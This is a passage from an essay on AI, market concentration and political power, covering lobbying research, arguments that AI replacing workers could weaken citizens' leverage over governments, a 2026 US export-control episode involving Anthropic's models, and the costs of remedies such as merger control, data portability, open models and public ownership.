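Critics replied that the affluent and the middle class mostly want the same things. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 questions. The affluent got their way on 53% of those and the middle class on 47%. Peter Enns showed that policy can follow middle-class opinion closely even if politicians listen only to the affluent. Gilens and Page answered that getting what you want because richer people want it too isn't influence. They are right, but the overlap makes it hard to measure each group's influence separately.

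Either way, the study is weak evidence about giant firms. The people it counted as affluent were closer to successful dentists than to billionaires, and it didn't test whether concentrated industries get more of what they want.

There is a good theoretical reason to expect concentration to increase lobbying. Suppose a favourable rule is worth $100 million to an industry, and lobbying for it costs $5 million. With 100 equal companies, each would gain $1 million, so none would pay for the lobbying alone. With four, each would gain $25 million, so any of them would pay. Small companies can share the cost through a trade association, but each is tempted to let the others pay.

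Bo Cowgill, Andrea Prat and Tommaso Valletti tested this with American mergers from 1999 to 2017. They found that mergers were associated with more lobbying by both the companies and their trade associations. The link with campaign contributions was weaker. Some companies may have merged and lobbied for the same reason, such as an expected change in regulation.

More lobbying doesn't guarantee success. In a study of energy legislation, Karam Kang found that lobbying changed a policy's chance of passing only slightly, yet earned an average return of more than 130%, because the policies were worth so much. In an experiment by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, a political group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend when their offices were told that the people coming were donors.

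Larger firms probably try harder to influence politics, and money helps people get policymakers to listen. But this is far from proof that a dominant firm can buy the policies it wants, especially when other rich companies oppose them.

### Rulers who need people

Hayek and Friedman assumed that someone would want to hire the dissenter. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, ask what would happen if AI did most work better and more cheaply than people. They argue that institutions keep serving people partly because of voting and consumer choice, but also because they need people's work, which may matter more.

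Even a dictator needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Officials can delay a bad order, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI did their jobs, a ruler would need the cooperation of far fewer people. Developers could train AI officials to refuse unlawful orders, but the ruler might then look for a developer willing to train them differently.

Taxes work in a similar way. Suppose a government raises $100 billion a year, including $60 billion from workers. If a tenth of the workers stop work in protest, the government loses $6 billion. If AI companies instead pay $95 billion of the total and workers pay $5 billion, the same protest costs the government $0.5 billion.

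Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call this loss of incentives the intelligence curse, after the resource curse that affects many oil states. A government that lives on oil money gains little from educating its people. One that lived on AI profits might gain even less, because it couldn't run out of AI and need its people's work again, as an oil state could when its oil runs out.

Drago and Laine's own examples show that autocracies with similar resource wealth can treat their people very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea have had similar resource income per person, and each had a single autocrat for decades. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Research that Drago and Laine cite attributes the welfare states of Oman and most other Gulf monarchies to rulers' fear of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that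 this fear would protect people from a government with AI surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Norway escaped the curse in another way. It was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine conclude that a country probably needs to be a democracy before AI replaces its workers. They suggest tracking the share of government revenue that comes from companies. Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil provides about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

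Political scientists still disagree about whether the resource curse exists. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found that oil didn't generally make them less democratic. Instead, countries with weak institutions may have developed little except oil.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the gradual disempowerment argument for leaving out conflict. In that argument, every feedback loop makes matters worse and nobody organises effective opposition. But people who expected to lose their influence might strike, vote for restrictions or riot long before AI made them unnecessary. This is a good objection to treating the outcome as inevitable. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, though, and argue that companies would use their growing wealth to overcome it. A backlash would also have to come early, while strikes could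 still do economic damage.

All of this could happen without giant planners, because a thousand small companies staffed by AI agents would need as few workers as one giant firm. Breaking up large firms would give people more sellers to choose from and spread political influence more widely, but it wouldn't restore workers' bargaining power if none of the smaller firms wanted to hire them.

### Big firms as a check

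Large firms can also protect people from governments. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order requiring Apple to write software to help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple refused, arguing that the software would endanger its other customers, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way into the phone. A small phone maker might not have been able to afford the legal fight.

A few large companies may compete fiercely on price without competing politically. Two companies selling nearly the same product can push the price down almost to cost, as long as they don't collude. But they may still want the same tax break, and because there are only two of them, they can easily lobby for it together.

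Having many independent owners doesn't always provide a check either. Friedman argued that markets protect minorities because people who buy bread don't know who grew the wheat, but employers see the people they hire. In the American South, thousands of separate businesses discriminated against Black workers for generations, partly because of segregation laws and partly by choice. John Donohue and James Heckman found that federal pressure in the 1960s did much to raise Black workers' pay there, so in this case central power gave people choices that dispersed owners had denied them.

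Alex Chalmers, whom Belshaw quotes in *The concentration of power in AI labs*, argues that freedom depends on power "being answerable to more than one authority at a time", which is a more useful test than a firm's size. Hospitals, universities and professional bodies could each set rules for AI in their own fields, so its developers would have to satisfy all of them. Chalmers concedes that this wouldn't change how few companies build the most powerful models.

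### The withdrawal of June 2026

The US government has already shown how much power it has over a leading AI company. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company needed a licence to give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to them. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters reported that Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

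The department lifted the controls on 30 June. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* says that Anthropic had added safeguards, but Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) says it wasn't immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

States can therefore still check AI companies, since one letter was enough to take a leading developer's best products off the market. It is less clear who was checking the state. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government didn't publish the order. According to S&P Global (2026), a senior official told Congress that other agencies hadn't reviewed the order and didn't need to. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New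 Power Over AI Models* (2026) says that using export law to control who may use a model is unprecedented.

The number of companies also mattered, because officials could remove two of the world's most advanced models by writing to one company. This would have been harder if 50 companies had offered similar models, and impossible if people had already downloaded copies. High concentration may help a government supervise an industry, but it also makes the industry easier to take over.

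Some later events suggest closer ties between the state and the companies. Before lifting the controls, the government let Anthropic give trusted partners access. DW reported that Anthropic would work with the government on a protocol, and that OpenAI had been asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. An October 2026 article in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice, although the president's June executive order on AI had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

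Licensing is still far from a merged planner. Governments also license medicines, but drug companies decide which ones to develop and compete to sell them. Anthropic and OpenAI likewise remain rivals with separate owners. The clearest signs of a merger would be officials choosing which models the companies build, directing their computing power, or protecting them from new competitors in return for obedience. Officials would then hold both of Friedman's kinds of power, economic and political, regardless of who formally owned the companies.

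### What the remedies would cost

Merger control is the most familiar way to keep ownership dispersed, but it doesn't stop companies from outgrowing their rivals, and some of the mergers it blocks would have cut costs. Regulators mostly look at prices and competition, so they would miss a merger whose only harm was political. Letting them consider political power would give them more discretion, which would make it easier for them to punish unfriendly companies. In 2017 the Justice Department sued to stop AT&T from buying Time Warner, which owned CNN, a news channel that President Trump often attacked. The department lost in court. It denied any political motive, but many people suspected one.

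Interoperability and data portability make it easier for customers to leave a company, without the government having to break it up. If a shop can move ten years of sales records to another AI provider, its current provider has less power over it. European law already gives people and businesses some rights of this kind, while American courts are still deciding whether shoppers may use their own AI agents on Amazon. The main risks are to privacy and security. Facebook once let outside apps collect data about their users' friends, and the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data about as many as 87 million people through one of those apps.

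Buterin would go further and require companies to let their technology spread. His examples include the European rule that phones must use a common charging port, and bans on contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. He also suggests taxing products according to how proprietary they are, with no tax on companies that share their technology.

Forced sharing can discourage invention if it comes too early. Suppose a new system costs $100 million to develop and earns $40 million a year until competitors can copy it. The developer loses $20 million if it has to share the system after two years, but makes a $20 million profit if it can wait three. A government would have to choose the delay without knowing how much each invention cost to develop, and companies would have good reason to exaggerate their costs.

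Open models spread control more widely than any of these measures, because nobody can take back a downloaded copy. This also makes them dangerous, since a criminal can retrain a copy to remove its safeguards. A sensible compromise might be to release models only after testers have had time to look for serious risks, and to keep the most dangerous ones closed. Independent developers would then always be somewhat behind the leaders and would still depend on a few chip suppliers.

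Public or shared ownership is the only one of these remedies that would give people an income from AI after they had lost their jobs. The state could own part of the AI companies and pay everyone a dividend. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that this would make citizens depend on the state just as the state stopped depending on them. Alaska pays residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund. The governor cut the 2016 payment by about half to save money, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut.

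Giving people their own shares would make the income harder to take away, but some might sell their shares. Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in the early 1990s. Many sold them cheaply, and a small number of people ended up controlling much of the country's industry. A ban on selling would prevent this, but it would also stop people from cashing in their shares in an emergency. Small shareholders also rarely have much say in how a company is run, so they would need voting rights they could use together.

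Countries may hesitate to adopt any remedy that slows their AI industry. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries protect their citizens' influence, people could have the least influence in the most powerful economies. That concern is strongest for broad limits on what AI may do. A right to move one's data to another provider would slow the industry much less, and could even help a country's newer companies grow.
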